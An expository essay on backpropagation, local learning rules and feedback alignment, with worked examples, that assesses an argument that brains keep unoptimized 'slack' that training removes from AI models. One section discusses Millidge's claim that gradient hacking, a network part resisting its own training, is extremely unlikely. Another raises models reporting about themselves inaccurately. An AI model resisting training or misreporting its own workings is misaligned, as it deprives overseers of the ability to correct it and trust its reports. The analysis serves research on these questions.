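# Local learning rules, backpropagation, and the unoptimized patterns they leave in a mind

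## Credit assignment and how backpropagation does it

Brains and artificial neural networks both learn by changing the strength of connections between neurons, though probably not by the same method. Some writers think the way a mind learns determines how much unneeded or harmful structure it keeps. They argue that a brain keeps inefficient internal patterns for a lifetime, while training removes them from an AI model.

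An artificial neuron holds a single number, its activity. To compute it, the neuron multiplies the activity of each neuron that feeds into it by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Each weight is the strength of one connection, the counterpart of a synapse in the brain. Neurons are arranged in layers, and activity passes from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, and training adjusts the weights to lower it.

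Credit assignment means working out how much each connection contributed to a good or bad result. It is the hard part of deciding which weights to adjust, and by how much. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give the example of a child learning to name letters. A wrong answer may come from bad connections in visual areas, in speech areas, in the associative areas between them, or in several of these at once. Credit assignment is difficult because a synapse can be far from the result it affects. Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning, the Learning Channel*, note that if everything were enlarged a million times, a synapse would be the size of a fist and the tennis racket it helps to control would be 1,000 miles away.

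### A chain of three weights

A very small network can show how backpropagation assigns credit. An input x = 1 passes through three weights in a row, w1 = 2, w2 = 0.5 and w3 = 1, with one neuron after each weight and no nonlinear function. The first hidden neuron has the value 2 × 1 = 2, the second has 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 1 × 1 = 1. The target is 2. If the loss is half the squared difference between output and target, which is a common choice, it starts at 0.5.

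The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. One could estimate it by changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network. If w1 rises from 2 to 2.01 and the other weights stay fixed, the output rises to 1.005 and the loss falls to about 0.495, so the loss changes by about −0.5 per unit of w1. This method is practical for three weights but not for billions, because each weight needs its own run of the network.

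Backpropagation computes the exact gradient by passing error signals back from the output through every layer. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, however many weights there are. The error signal at the output is the output minus the target, here −1. The gradient for w3 is that error signal times the activity coming into w3, so −1 × 1 = −1. Multiplying the error signal by w3 = 1, the weight between the second hidden neuron and the output, gives an error signal of −1 at that neuron. The gradient for w2 is then −1 × 2 = −2. Multiplying again, by w2 = 0.5, gives an error signal of −0.5 at the first hidden neuron. The gradient for w1 is then −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which agrees with the trial.

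| Weight | Old value | Activity coming in | Error signal at the receiving neuron | Gradient | Value after one step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.05 |
| w2 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.7 |
| w3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |

A learning step moves every weight slightly against its gradient. All three gradients are negative, so all three weights go up, and the new output is 2.05 × 0.7 × 1.1, or about 1.58. The loss drops to about 0.09. The gradient is accurate only for very small changes, and a step size of 0.1 is not very small here. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.525, which is more than the whole original loss, but the actual fall is about 0.41. This is one reason training uses many small steps.

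The procedure is the same in larger networks, though the arithmetic is more complicated. A neuron usually feeds many others, so its error signal is the sum of their error signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and that sum is then multiplied by the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function. Each weight still changes in proportion to the activity of the neuron it comes from times the error signal of the neuron it goes to.

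Learning does not require the exact gradient. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg and Savin, 2023) derives a weaker condition that any learning rule can meet. If the weight changes are small, and multiplying each one by its entry in the gradient gives products that add up to a negative number, the loss goes down. For example, raising w3 by 0.1 while leaving w1 and w2 unchanged meets this condition, and the loss falls to 0.405. So a brain could improve with a fairly rough version of the gradient, as long as it points in broadly the right direction.

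### What the correction to w1 depends on

The gradient for w1 is (output − target) × w3 × w2 × x, which includes every weight between w1 and the output.

If w3 is changed to −1 and everything else stays the same, the output becomes −1, the error signal at the output becomes −3, and the gradient for w1 becomes −3 × −1 × 0.5 × 1 = +1.5. So w1 now has to go down, whereas in the original chain it had to go up. But the input to w1 is still 1, the neuron after it still has activity 2, and w1 itself is still 2. Any rule that computes the change to w1 from only those three numbers gives the same change in both networks, so it cannot be right in both.

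Broadcasting the output's error to every connection does not fix such a rule. If w3 stays at −1 and the target moves to 0, the output is too low by 1, as it was at the start, but the gradient for w1 is now +0.5 instead of −0.5. The numbers at w1 and the broadcast error both match the original chain, yet the correction to w1 must have the opposite sign.

A learner can find the sign by experiment instead. REINFORCE, a classic algorithm for learning from reward, lets neurons vary at random and strengthens the variations that come with better results. This works, but Bredenberg and Savin point out that its performance decays rapidly as the network grows, the inputs become more complex and the delay before the reward lengthens, mainly because its gradient estimates become so noisy.

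Baldi and Sadowski conclude more generally that when every layer in a stack learns only from the activity around it, the stack can learn interesting representations (patterns of activity that encode the input) but not complex input-output functions, even when the top layer has access to the targets. They attribute this limit to the lack of a channel that carries information about the targets back to the deep layers.

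### Two things that "local" can mean

A local rule is a learning rule in which the change to a connection depends only on signals physically available at that connection. Baldi and Sadowski insist on listing those signals before choosing the formula, and backpropagation shows why. Its formula multiplies the incoming activity by the error signal at the receiving neuron, so whether it is a local rule depends on whether the error signal counts as a local variable. In the chain, w1 would need only one number besides the incoming activity, the −0.5 at its receiving neuron, which already includes all the dependence on w2 and w3. Much of the dispute about backpropagation in the brain is about whether neurons have some way of delivering that error signal.

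Bredenberg and Savin call locality "a slippery concept" because so little is known about which biochemical signals a synapse has access to. They are willing to let a local rule use dopamine and other neuromodulators, chemicals that carry information about reward or salience diffusely through the brain, even though that information is global. *Reverse Differentiation via Predictive Coding* (2021) has a stricter standard, under which a weight change may depend only on the activity of the two neurons that the weight connects. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) uses the term more loosely. It separates per-synapse learning from computations that pool activity over a layer or a whole module, but applies the phrase "local plasticity" to the entire system because no label-derived error or cross-layer gradient drives the learning.

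"Local" can also describe the goal that a weight change serves, which is a separate matter from the signals it uses. A local objective is a goal for one layer or neuron alone, without reference to the network's final output. *Towards Interpretable Deep Local Learning with Successive Gradient Reconciliation* (2024) analyzes this kind of training, in which every layer has its own loss and the gradient of the second layer's loss never enters the first layer.

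Suppose the first hidden neuron in the chain has its own loss, half the squared difference between its activity and the target of 2. Its activity is already 2, so its loss is zero and w1 doesn't change, even though the network's output is still 1. Here w2 and w3 could close the gap by themselves, but nothing would move w1 toward a value that worked better with them. The 2024 paper's remedy is to add a term to the layer losses that penalizes disagreement between the gradients of two neighbouring layers at the activity they share.

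A learning rule can be local in one sense but not the other. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning rules, lists the reach of an update and the source of its objective in separate columns. Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together, is local in both senses. In equilibrium propagation, each weight changes according to nearby activity, but a target at the network's output has already influenced that activity, so the signals are local and the objective is not. This matters for any argument that local learning leaves inefficiency behind, because a connection that uses only signals from its surroundings may still receive the right correction for the whole network if the information has reached those surroundings by some other route.

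Training each layer on a local objective may also reduce a global loss. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, grade locality by how much downstream information a layer's objective can use. At degree 1, it can use only the layer's own inputs, weights and outputs, and each further degree adds one more layer downstream. They write each layer's objective as a weighted sum of simple polynomial terms and train small networks on these objectives. They then measure the resulting global loss, adjust the coefficients of the terms, and repeat the process with fresh networks.

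One of their tests used a three-layer network at degree 2, where the first layer's objective has no access to the output layer or the correct label. The task was to classify handwritten digits from a single row of pixels, and the researchers found the rules on the digits 0 to 4 and tested them on 5 to 9. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% for a network whose first layer stayed frozen at its random starting values. The first layer had evidently learned something useful for a goal that was not part of its own objective. What it learned was not remarkable, though, because freezing that layer to the principal components of the data (the directions in which the inputs vary most) gave 68%. The search for the coefficients also used backpropagation through the whole course of training, so the global loss had shaped the local objectives before any network learned from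 them.

### Why backpropagation looks hard for neurons

The oldest worry about backpropagation in the brain is how the error signal would reach the neurons, and Whittington and Bogacz make this the main focus of their review. A standard artificial network computes only in the forward direction, and a separate algorithm works out the errors. A brain has no such algorithm, so its own neurons would have to compute and carry the errors.

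They would also need symmetric feedback weights. When the error signal in the chain moved from the output to the second hidden neuron, backpropagation multiplied it by w3, the same weight that had carried activity forward. A chemical synapse transmits in essentially one direction, so a brain would need a second connection running backward with the same strength, and the two would have to stay matched while both were changing. For whole layers, *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) explains that the feedback pathway must carry the exact transpose of the forward weights, which is the same table of numbers with rows and columns exchanged. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987. According to Whittington and Bogacz, neurons in the cortex connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always, and even paired connections would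 need some way to match their weights. In the chain, if w3 flips to −1 while its backward partner stays at +1, w1 moves the wrong way. Learning may not need exact symmetry, though. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that even random feedback weights can carry useful teaching signals.

Backpropagation also depends on timing. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists two linked requirements: separate phases for the forward and backward passes, and stored activity from the first for use in the second. The correction to w2, for example, used the value 2 from the first hidden neuron. If that neuron is already responding to the next thing the animal sees, the value is gone, and *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2023) concludes that biological neurons would need some way to memorize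 their forward signals. The phases also lock the network, because no weight can change until activity has reached the output and the errors have come back. Learning from sequences makes these problems worse. The standard method, backpropagation through time, treats the network's successive states as layers and passes errors back through all of them, and Al Mubasher and Awad consider this the least biologically plausible case.

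Backpropagation also doesn't match the way real neurons fire. It uses the slope of each neuron's response, which is easy to define when a unit's output varies smoothly, but real neurons fire in discrete spikes, which have no obvious slope.

These objections apply to the textbook procedure, and a brain could still arrive at similar corrections by other means. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulated a cortical circuit in which one population of neurons represents the input and another carries errors. The circuit learns continuously, without separate phases, and its dynamics approximate backpropagation. The team took the connections between areas from measurements in the macaque visual cortex. Because this is a simulation, it can show that such a circuit is possible but not that brains contain one.

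### Backpropagation in current AI models

A computer has none of these problems. It can read w3 in either direction, keep the forward activity in memory and hold the weights still while the errors travel back. *MONET* (2026) divides training into a forward pass, a backward pass that reuses activity saved during the forward pass, and a weight update. Storing this activity looks implausible in a neuron, but in a computer it just takes memory. Engineers often reduce the memory needed by discarding part of the activity and recomputing it when the backward pass needs it.

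The weight update is usually more elaborate than the plain step in the chain. The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, may keep a running average of past gradients. Recipes often add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that open frontier mixture-of-experts models (which send each piece of input through only some of their parts) released since 2025 with published recipes were trained with Muon, rather than the older AdamW, as the main optimizer. Both optimizers use gradients computed by backpropagation.

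Backpropagation trains today's frontier models, and no other method seriously competes with it there. The textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience calls gradient descent by backpropagation the "effectively universal standard" for state-of-the-art systems. Al Mubasher and Awad classified 32 pairings of a network type with a learning method, which they chose to represent the field rather than to cover all of it, and put 16 under global gradients. They also found no alternative that matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. They say they would change their minds about scale if a strictly local rule equaled backpropagation on the full ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, or on a GPT-class language model, with comparable computing power.

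## The argument that brains keep unoptimized patterns and backpropagation removes them

If backpropagation trains AI models and some more local method trains brains, the two methods may also leave different things uncorrected. The pseudonymous writer orthonormal argues that they do in *orthonormal's Shortform* (2019), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. The page dates from 2019, but the argument is from 2026. One of orthonormal's replies borrows a phrase from Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published on 15 April 2026.

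The exchange began over whether to believe what a language model says about itself. In the opening comment, orthonormal claimed that training puts much stronger selective pressure on a model's thinking than genes and life experience put on an animal's. Human minds, orthonormal wrote, have "a lot of slack", while the competition between patterns in a language model is "a knife fight in a phone booth". The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed about genes but asked why learning over a lifetime should exert weaker pressure than training does. In reply, orthonormal pointed to backpropagation.

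A "pattern" here is something like a belief, a habit or a way of reaching conclusions. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses the term for a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, perhaps only in certain contexts, and that can gain or lose influence through selection.

Spread over several comments, the argument comes to five premises:

1. In a brain, the change to a neuron's connections depends only on signals from about one step away, or at most a few steps.
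2. Neurons therefore settle into balance with their neighbours, and rare, unremarkable errors never reach the patterns far upstream that helped to cause them.
3. Backpropagation pushes everything upstream of an error in a direction that reduces it, every time the error occurs.
4. Brains therefore keep slack, meaning internal structure that training neither needs nor corrects, and trained networks lack it.
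5. Human intuitions about inner life therefore mislead people when they apply them to AI models, above all when they read a model's reports about itself.

### Which way is upstream

In a network, errors enter at the output, where the loss compares the answer with the target. In orthonormal's picture of the brain, they enter at the senses, when what a person sees or hears doesn't match what the brain predicted. In both cases, "upstream" means toward whatever produced the wrong answer or prediction. In the chain of three weights, the weight furthest upstream is w1, right next to the input, whereas in the brain the general expectations that generate predictions are furthest upstream, far from the eyes and ears.

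So the brain's counterpart to w1 is something more like a conviction about how strangers behave. It is not the early visual cortex, although that also sits next to the input. Comparing a network's first layers with the first stages of vision would therefore test the argument on the wrong part of the brain.

A brain also gets errors other than surprises at the senses. Kokotajlo's example was a joke that he thought harmless but that met with frowns. The frowns were both a surprise and a bad outcome, and neuromodulators such as dopamine could signal the bad outcome to neurons at any distance from the senses. A broadcast signal can't specify which way each connection should change, as the chain showed when w3 became −1, so it may be too crude to clean up distant patterns. The argument depends on the signal being too crude, but orthonormal's comments don't discuss it.

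### How an error could fail to travel

Local updates leave lasting unoptimized patterns because corrections spread slowly. When a prediction fails, the neurons nearest the error change a little. When it fails again, those neurons change a bit more, and the ones just behind them begin adjusting to the altered signals they receive. According to orthonormal, only errors that happen often enough will eventually cause changes deep in the brain.

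For example, suppose a row of neurons leads inward from the senses. Each has the value 0, and correcting an error requires all of them to move to 1. Each time the error occurs, the neuron nearest the senses moves halfway to 1, and every other neuron moves halfway to the value its neighbour on the sensory side had just before the move.

| Occurrences of the error | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
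|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The twentieth neuron doesn't move until the twentieth occurrence, and then only by about a millionth of the required amount. If the error happens every day, that neuron makes more than 99% of the change within two months. If it happens once a decade, the neuron first moves after about two centuries. The calculation also assumes that nothing undoes the changes between one error and the next. In a brain, ordinary experience might pull the nearest neurons back to their old values each time, which would make the cascade even slower.

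Backpropagation has no such delay. In the chain, w1 got its correction in the same step as w3.

However, the first premise does not establish the second. In orthonormal's account, the signals from nearby neurons "screen off" those from distant ones, so once the nearby signals are known, the distant ones make no further difference to the update. This is also true of backpropagation. In the chain, the error signal of −0.5 next to w1 screened off w2 and w3, yet the correction to w1 was still right for the whole network.

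The second premise requires more than locality. The signals near a distant neuron must also carry too little information about the error when the neuron updates. The halfway rule guarantees this by letting information about the error travel only one step per occurrence. If neurons could instead pass signals back and forth many times before any connection changed, a single error might reach all of them, even though every update would still use only nearby signals. So the second premise depends on how far activity travels before learning happens.

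### Millidge's case that gradient descent leaves no slack

Beren Millidge had defended the part of the argument about AI training in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (January 2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture. He discusses gradient descent, which moves every weight against its gradient, and limits his claim to training on data that the model's own outputs do not affect.

He attributes five properties to gradient descent. It updates all the weights at once, each according to its exact effect on the loss, so no part of the network that influences the loss is exempt. It moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It keeps no record of past effects, so a part that raises the loss now is changed even if it lowered the loss earlier. It considers each weight's effect separately and ignores how changes to several weights would interact. Finally, it calculates these effects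 for infinitely small changes, whatever the size of the actual step.

Millidge concludes from this that gradient descent adjusts the whole causal path to the loss and "leaves no slack". If a circuit contributes to a bad output, gradient descent changes its inputs, internal weights and outputs together, along with any parts of the network that use those outputs. He therefore argues that a part of a network that worked against training would be extremely unlikely to survive.

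Taking the steepest way down is the property that matters most for the comparison with brains. Bredenberg and Savin showed that a learner can improve with changes that agree only roughly with the gradient. In the chain, a learner that changed only w3 would gradually raise it from 1 to 2. The output would then be 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is on target, with w1 and w2 unchanged. This does no harm here because w3 can make up for the other two weights. In a harder task it might not be able to, and any fault in w1 would remain. Millidge puts genetic algorithms, which generate random variations and keep the better ones, in this looser class of methods. If brains follow the gradient only roughly, they belong in it too. But Millidge's own comparison is with evolution and living things in general, and he offers no evidence about how neurons learn.

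He also concedes that gradient descent in practice falls short of the ideal:

- Engineers usually clip gradients, which puts a ceiling on the size of an update. A part of the network with very large weights might then need a great many steps to change much.
- Each update averages the gradients from a batch of examples, and pushes from different examples can cancel out.
- In flat or badly conditioned regions, where the loss hardly responds to some weights or responds very unevenly, a harmful part could last for an entire training run.
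- Some architectures contain stop-gradients, places where the designers deliberately block the error signal, or steps with no usable slope.

Millidge expects better optimizers to shrink the problem of flat regions, since they are less sensitive to the shape of the loss. Optimizers that average past gradients also depart from his ideal, since the average is in effect a short record of them. None of this overturns his main point, but it does mean that backpropagation leaves little slack rather than none, in places that engineers can mostly identify.

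### Harmful slack and neutral slack

Millidge's claim is about structure that affects the loss. The word "slack" also covers structure that has no effect on the loss, and the claim gives no reason to expect backpropagation to remove that kind.

Harmful slack is structure that makes results worse but that training leaves in place. Neutral slack is structure that doesn't affect the loss, so training puts no pressure on it to change. orthonormal describes an "inefficient cognitive pattern" that helps cause occasional errors, which makes it harmful slack. A roundabout train of thought that always reaches the right answer would be neutral slack if nothing in the loss penalizes the detour.

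These definitions need a measure of results and an end point, and the thread specifies neither. A network's results can be measured by its loss, but nobody has written down a loss for a human life, and a belief that makes a person's predictions worse may be good for their mood or friendships. An end point is needed because a bad pattern that is still being corrected is not yet slack, since training may still remove it. The natural end point is the end of training for a network and the end of life for a person.

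**A superstition that does harm once a decade.** Suppose a man refuses to sign anything on a Friday, and about every ten years this loses him a good business deal. If he keeps the superstition until he dies and it brings him no benefit, it is harmful slack. He may keep it because the error never reaches the superstition, which is orthonormal's explanation, or because the error reaches it every time but happens too rarely to change it much. Backpropagation solves only the first problem. An example that appears once in a training run sends a correction to every weight that contributed to the error, but the pattern may well survive a single small correction. A superstition that lasts for decades is therefore only weak evidence that the error is too distant to reach it, because rarity alone could explain why it lasts.

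**A neuron that doesn't affect the output** is neutral slack only if it has no outgoing connection. Suppose a side neuron is added to the original chain. It receives the input through a weight of 3, so its activity is 3, and it connects to the output through a weight of 0. The output is still 1 and the error signal there is still −1. The gradient for the side neuron's incoming weight is −1 × 0 × 1 = 0, so backpropagation doesn't change that weight. But the gradient for its outgoing weight is the error signal times the side neuron's activity, −1 × 3 = −3. One step of size 0.1 raises that weight from 0 to 0.3, and the neuron now affects the output. If it had no outgoing connection at all, no error could ever change it. In a brain, even that neuron might not be quite neutral, since it uses energy whenever it fires.

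Suppose a habit lowers loss by 1 unit in 99 cases out of 100 and raises it by 20 units in the remaining case. Over a hundred cases it lowers loss by 79 units, so it is not slack of either kind, even though it sometimes causes a real error. Backpropagation would trace each of those errors back to the habit but still, on balance, strengthen it. If the habit raised loss by 200 units in the rare case, the net effect would be an increase of 101 units, and training would weaken it. However, if the learner could have kept the habit and learned an exception for the rare case, the missing exception is harmful slack, because it is a flaw that training has left in place. Whether a quirk counts as slack therefore depends on what else the learner could have learned, which is much easier to work out for a small network than for a person.

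The habit also shows why pushing on every weight doesn't necessarily remove every bad pattern. Gradients change weights, and one weight may serve several patterns, but the picture of patterns competing for survival treats each one as a unit that wins or loses. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with a similar Darwinian picture of circuits in a network but came to doubt it because its predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. The third premise is close to a mathematical fact about weights, but the fourth, which is about patterns, doesn't follow from it without some account of how weights and patterns are related.

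### Objections in the thread

Kokotajlo then asked how people learn anything deep at all, since their basic beliefs and desires would stay the same for life if rewards and punishments never reached them. orthonormal replied by describing the cascade and adding an exception for important one-time events. Attention keeps such an event active long enough for the brain to store it, and later recall repeats it often enough to spread the changes to other areas. This answers the question but narrows the claim considerably, because deep patterns do change, and only those whose errors are both rare and easy to overlook escape correction. The man's Friday superstition might not escape it, since a person who loses a lot of money tends to think about it afterwards.

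Another objection was that if corrections reach deep neurons slowly in brains but immediately in networks, networks should learn from less data than humans, yet in practice humans seem to need less. orthonormal answered that the brain does more than pass signals in one direction. Attention may bring together patterns far from the senses and let them correct one another without new evidence from outside. A simpler learner could need more data and still end up with some parts "more ruthlessly optimized within their context".

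That answer is coherent, because speed of learning and thoroughness of correction differ. But the more attention and memory help corrections reach deep patterns, the less those patterns are protected by their distance from the senses, and the second premise relies on that protection. The answer is also a hypothesis about what attention does, and orthonormal presents it as one.

The commenter "the gears to ascension" argued that updating everything in a network is "basically a bug", since it damages earlier learning. Many methods for continual learning, in which a network learns new things without losing old ones, deliberately restrict each update to the relevant part of the network, and the brain may restrict its updates for the same reason. The commenter was working from memory and named no studies, and orthonormal asked to see them. If the commenter is right, brains and networks still differ,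 but some of what looks like harmful slack would result from protecting patterns that are useful elsewhere, like the habit that helps in 99 cases.

A commenter whom orthonormal calls Thane objected that accurate knowledge of one's own mind is useful, so a strong optimizer should favour it, and the slack left by a weaker optimizer would fill mostly with noise. If so, the fifth premise may not follow from the fourth, because a model without that noise would lack nothing that makes human inner life what it is, and might even know itself better. In reply, orthonormal said that the transcripts of models describing themselves don't look like the work of unusually coherent minds, and that it can sometimes be advantageous to be one way and report another. Both points concern what training rewards a model for saying, and could be true even if brains and networks had exactly the same amount of slack.

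### What evidence could settle each premise

The premises need different kinds of evidence, and some of it is much easier to get than the rest.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A neuron's update depends on signals from about one step away | Recordings in which synapses change according to nearby activity alone | Recordings in which a synapse responds directly to signals from distant neurons |
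| 2. Rare errors never reach patterns far upstream | Realistic local rules under which distant connections stay the same after a few errors | Local rules that give distant connections the right correction after a single error |
| 3. Backpropagation pushes everything upstream every time | The mathematics of the gradient, for every weight that affects the loss | Training records in which clipping, cancellation or blocked gradients often stop the push |
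| 4. Brains keep slack that trained networks lack | Networks of the same design that keep more harmful patterns under a local rule than under backpropagation | Harmful patterns that regularly survive full training with backpropagation |
| 5. Human intuitions about inner life mislead when people apply them to models | Models whose self-reports fit their measured internals much worse than human reports fit human minds | Models whose self-reports fit their internals about as well, or that turn out to have human-like structure inside |

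Millidge's concessions make the third premise unusually easy to check. Engineers can record which gradients they clip, and they know in advance where an architecture blocks the error signal. The only case he considers hard to detect is cancellation between examples in a batch.

Stories of people who cling to bad ideas for a lifetime are weak evidence for the second premise, because people might also keep a bad idea if it rarely caused errors, had hidden benefits, or was protected as older learning. A better test would keep the frequency and size of an error fixed and vary only the number of steps between the error and the faulty connection. Researchers can do this in a simulated network, but in a living brain they would have to know where a belief is stored and how many synapses separate it from the senses.

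## Hebbian learning, random feedback and forward-forward

Whether a distant connection gets corrected depends on how much information about the error reaches it, and the best-known alternatives to backpropagation differ greatly in how much they provide. Under Hebb's rule, a connection gets no information about the error. Some other rules send the same reward signal to every connection, and others send each neuron its own rough error signal. Forward-forward, a method from 2022, gives every layer the correct answer but no information about how later layers use its output.

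### Hebbian learning

In its simplest form, Hebb's rule changes a weight by rate × x × y, where x is the incoming activity, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and the rate is a small constant. On its own the rule is unstable, because a larger weight makes y larger, which makes the weight grow faster still. Erkki Oja's rule of 1982 adds a decay term:

change in w = rate × y × (x − y·w)

The y × x part is Hebb's rule. The part subtracted from it is a decay that grows with the square of y and stops the weights from increasing without limit. *BioGrad* (2021), a method for training networks of spiking neurons, uses a similar decay to limit its feedback weights.

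Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs, both averaging zero. The first is the overall brightness of a scene relative to its usual level, with a variance of 4. The second is the difference in brightness between the left and right halves, with a variance of 1. The weights start at 0.6 and 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1. Averaged over many scenes, y² is 4 × 0.6² + 1 × 0.8² = 2.08. The average of y times the first input is 4 × 0.6, so the first weight changes by 0.1 × 0.6 × (4 − 2.08), about +0.12. The second changes by 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − 2.08), about −0.09. After ten such steps the weights are about 1.00 and 0.05, and the neuron responds almost entirely to overall brightness.

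Now suppose the task is to tell which side of the scene is brighter. Only the second input matters, and the neuron's activity barely reflects it. Later layers that depend on this neuron can do little better than guess. This is harmful slack, and more training would not remove it, because neither the correct answer nor the error appears in the formula. Even if the weights started at 0.1 and 0.99, which is nearly ideal for the task, the rule would gradually move them away.

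Hebbian learning improves a local objective rather than the network's results. Dexheimer, Gaudlitz and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent*, proved that one Hebbian rule based on spike timing noisily follows the gradient of its own loss and eventually picks out the most active input neuron. Improving a local objective helps with the task when the most prominent features of the input are also the useful ones, as they often are in photographs. SoftHebb, a Hebbian method in which neurons compete with one another, reaches 80.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, when a simple classifier is trained on its features using labels. That figure comes from a comparison in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026). Chen's own networks trained with backpropagation score about 94%.

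### One reward for every synapse

A three-factor rule multiplies the Hebbian product by a third signal, such as a reward signal that neuromodulators broadcast through the brain. If the reward comes later, a synapse can still use it by keeping an eligibility trace, a slowly fading record of the synapse's recent activity. Learning then depends on results, but every synapse gets the same signal, which also reflects what all the other neurons did.

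In a hypothetical network, 101 neurons each fire slightly more or slightly less than usual, at random. Each neuron that fires more adds 1 to the reward, and each that fires less subtracts 1. A neuron's effect on the reward is estimated at its synapses by multiplying its variation, +1 or −1, by the total reward. On average this gives 1, the neuron's true effect, but on any single trial the other 100 neurons add noise with a standard deviation of 10. With 10,001 neurons the noise is 100. Averaging over trials divides the noise by the square root of the number of trials, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about 100 trials in the small network and 10,000 in the large one.

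Lillicrap and colleagues say such rules learn more slowly in larger networks because of this growing variance. In their comparison on a simple function-fitting task, a rule that sent the same reward to every neuron learned slowly, while backpropagation reduced the loss rapidly.

This bears on the second premise of orthonormal's argument, that rare errors never reach the patterns far upstream. A broadcast reaches every synapse equally, so distance doesn't protect a pattern from correction, but rarity still does. A mistake that someone makes ten times in a lifetime provides only ten very noisy samples, and the pattern behind it would probably survive.

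### Sending errors back through random weights

Feedback alignment gives each neuron its own signal. It sends the output error back through fixed random weights instead of the forward weights, so no synapse needs to match another. The network improves as long as the signal points within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send. The angle is about 90 degrees at the start of training, so the signal is useless at first, but it becomes useful even though the feedback weights never change.

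The forward weights change to fit the feedback. For example, suppose a network has an input of 1, one hidden neuron, one output and a target of 1. The first weight starts at 0 and the second at −0.2. The feedback weight is fixed at +1, so its sign is initially opposite to that of the second weight. At each step, the first weight changes by 0.5 × (target − output) × feedback weight, and the second by 0.5 × (target − output) × hidden activity.

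| Step | First weight | Second weight | Output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The first step makes the output worse, but it also makes the hidden activity positive. The second weight then has to rise to close the shortfall, and at step 2 it becomes positive, like the feedback weight. From then on the first weight gets corrections with the right sign. Lillicrap and colleagues describe this as information about the feedback weights flowing into the first layer and from there into the second. To observe this, they split training into phases, changing only the lower weights, then only the upper ones, then the lower ones again. The lower layer began to learn from the feedback in the third phase.

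On handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1% over 20 runs, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. With half of the forward and feedback connections removed at random, its error rate was 2.4%. On another task, a four-layer network beat a three-layer one, and control runs with the first layer frozen confirmed that the deeper weights contributed to performance.

If the feedback weight in the small example were −1, both forward weights would end up negative and the output would be about as good. The signs of the forward weights therefore depend on the arbitrary sign of the feedback weight. They are neutral slack, meaning that the task doesn't require them and the loss creates no pressure to remove them.

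Random feedback works less well on harder problems. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, note that it scales poorly in deep networks and show how it can fail even in a tiny one. They trained a simulated cortical circuit with a chain of two main neurons to imitate another circuit. In about half of the runs, the feedback started with the wrong sign, and the weights then tended to move away from their targets. The forward weights probably have less room to adapt in a single chain than in a wide layer.

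Their remedy is a local rule for the feedback weights. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B more strongly than B excites A. B then tends to fire soon after A, while A responds to B later and less often. Both synapses have access to the same spikes, so each can detect the imbalance. The rule weakens a synapse when the receiving neuron fires just after the sending one, and strengthens it when the order is reversed. If both synapses follow the rule, their strengths converge to their average. If only one does, its strength converges to the other's. The rule needs random background firing, because without it a weak synapse might have no detectable effect on the timing. In the chain of two neurons, a feedback weight that started with the wrong sign pushed the forward weight in the wrong direction for about five passes through the data. The feedback weight then changed sign, and the forward weight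 reached its target.

The team also tested the rule on three sets of images, aligning the feedback in the last three layers of a five-layer network. On all three, backpropagation was the most accurate, followed by the new rule and then random feedback. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), a press release from September, emphasizes that synapses far apart can align in this way without communicating directly. But the two neurons must be connected in both directions, which is common in the cortex but far from universal.

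Caillon (2026), in *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, reports another way to improve random feedback. The reported method trains modern architectures, closes much of the gap to backpropagation, and lets layers update in parallel on the vast majority of steps.

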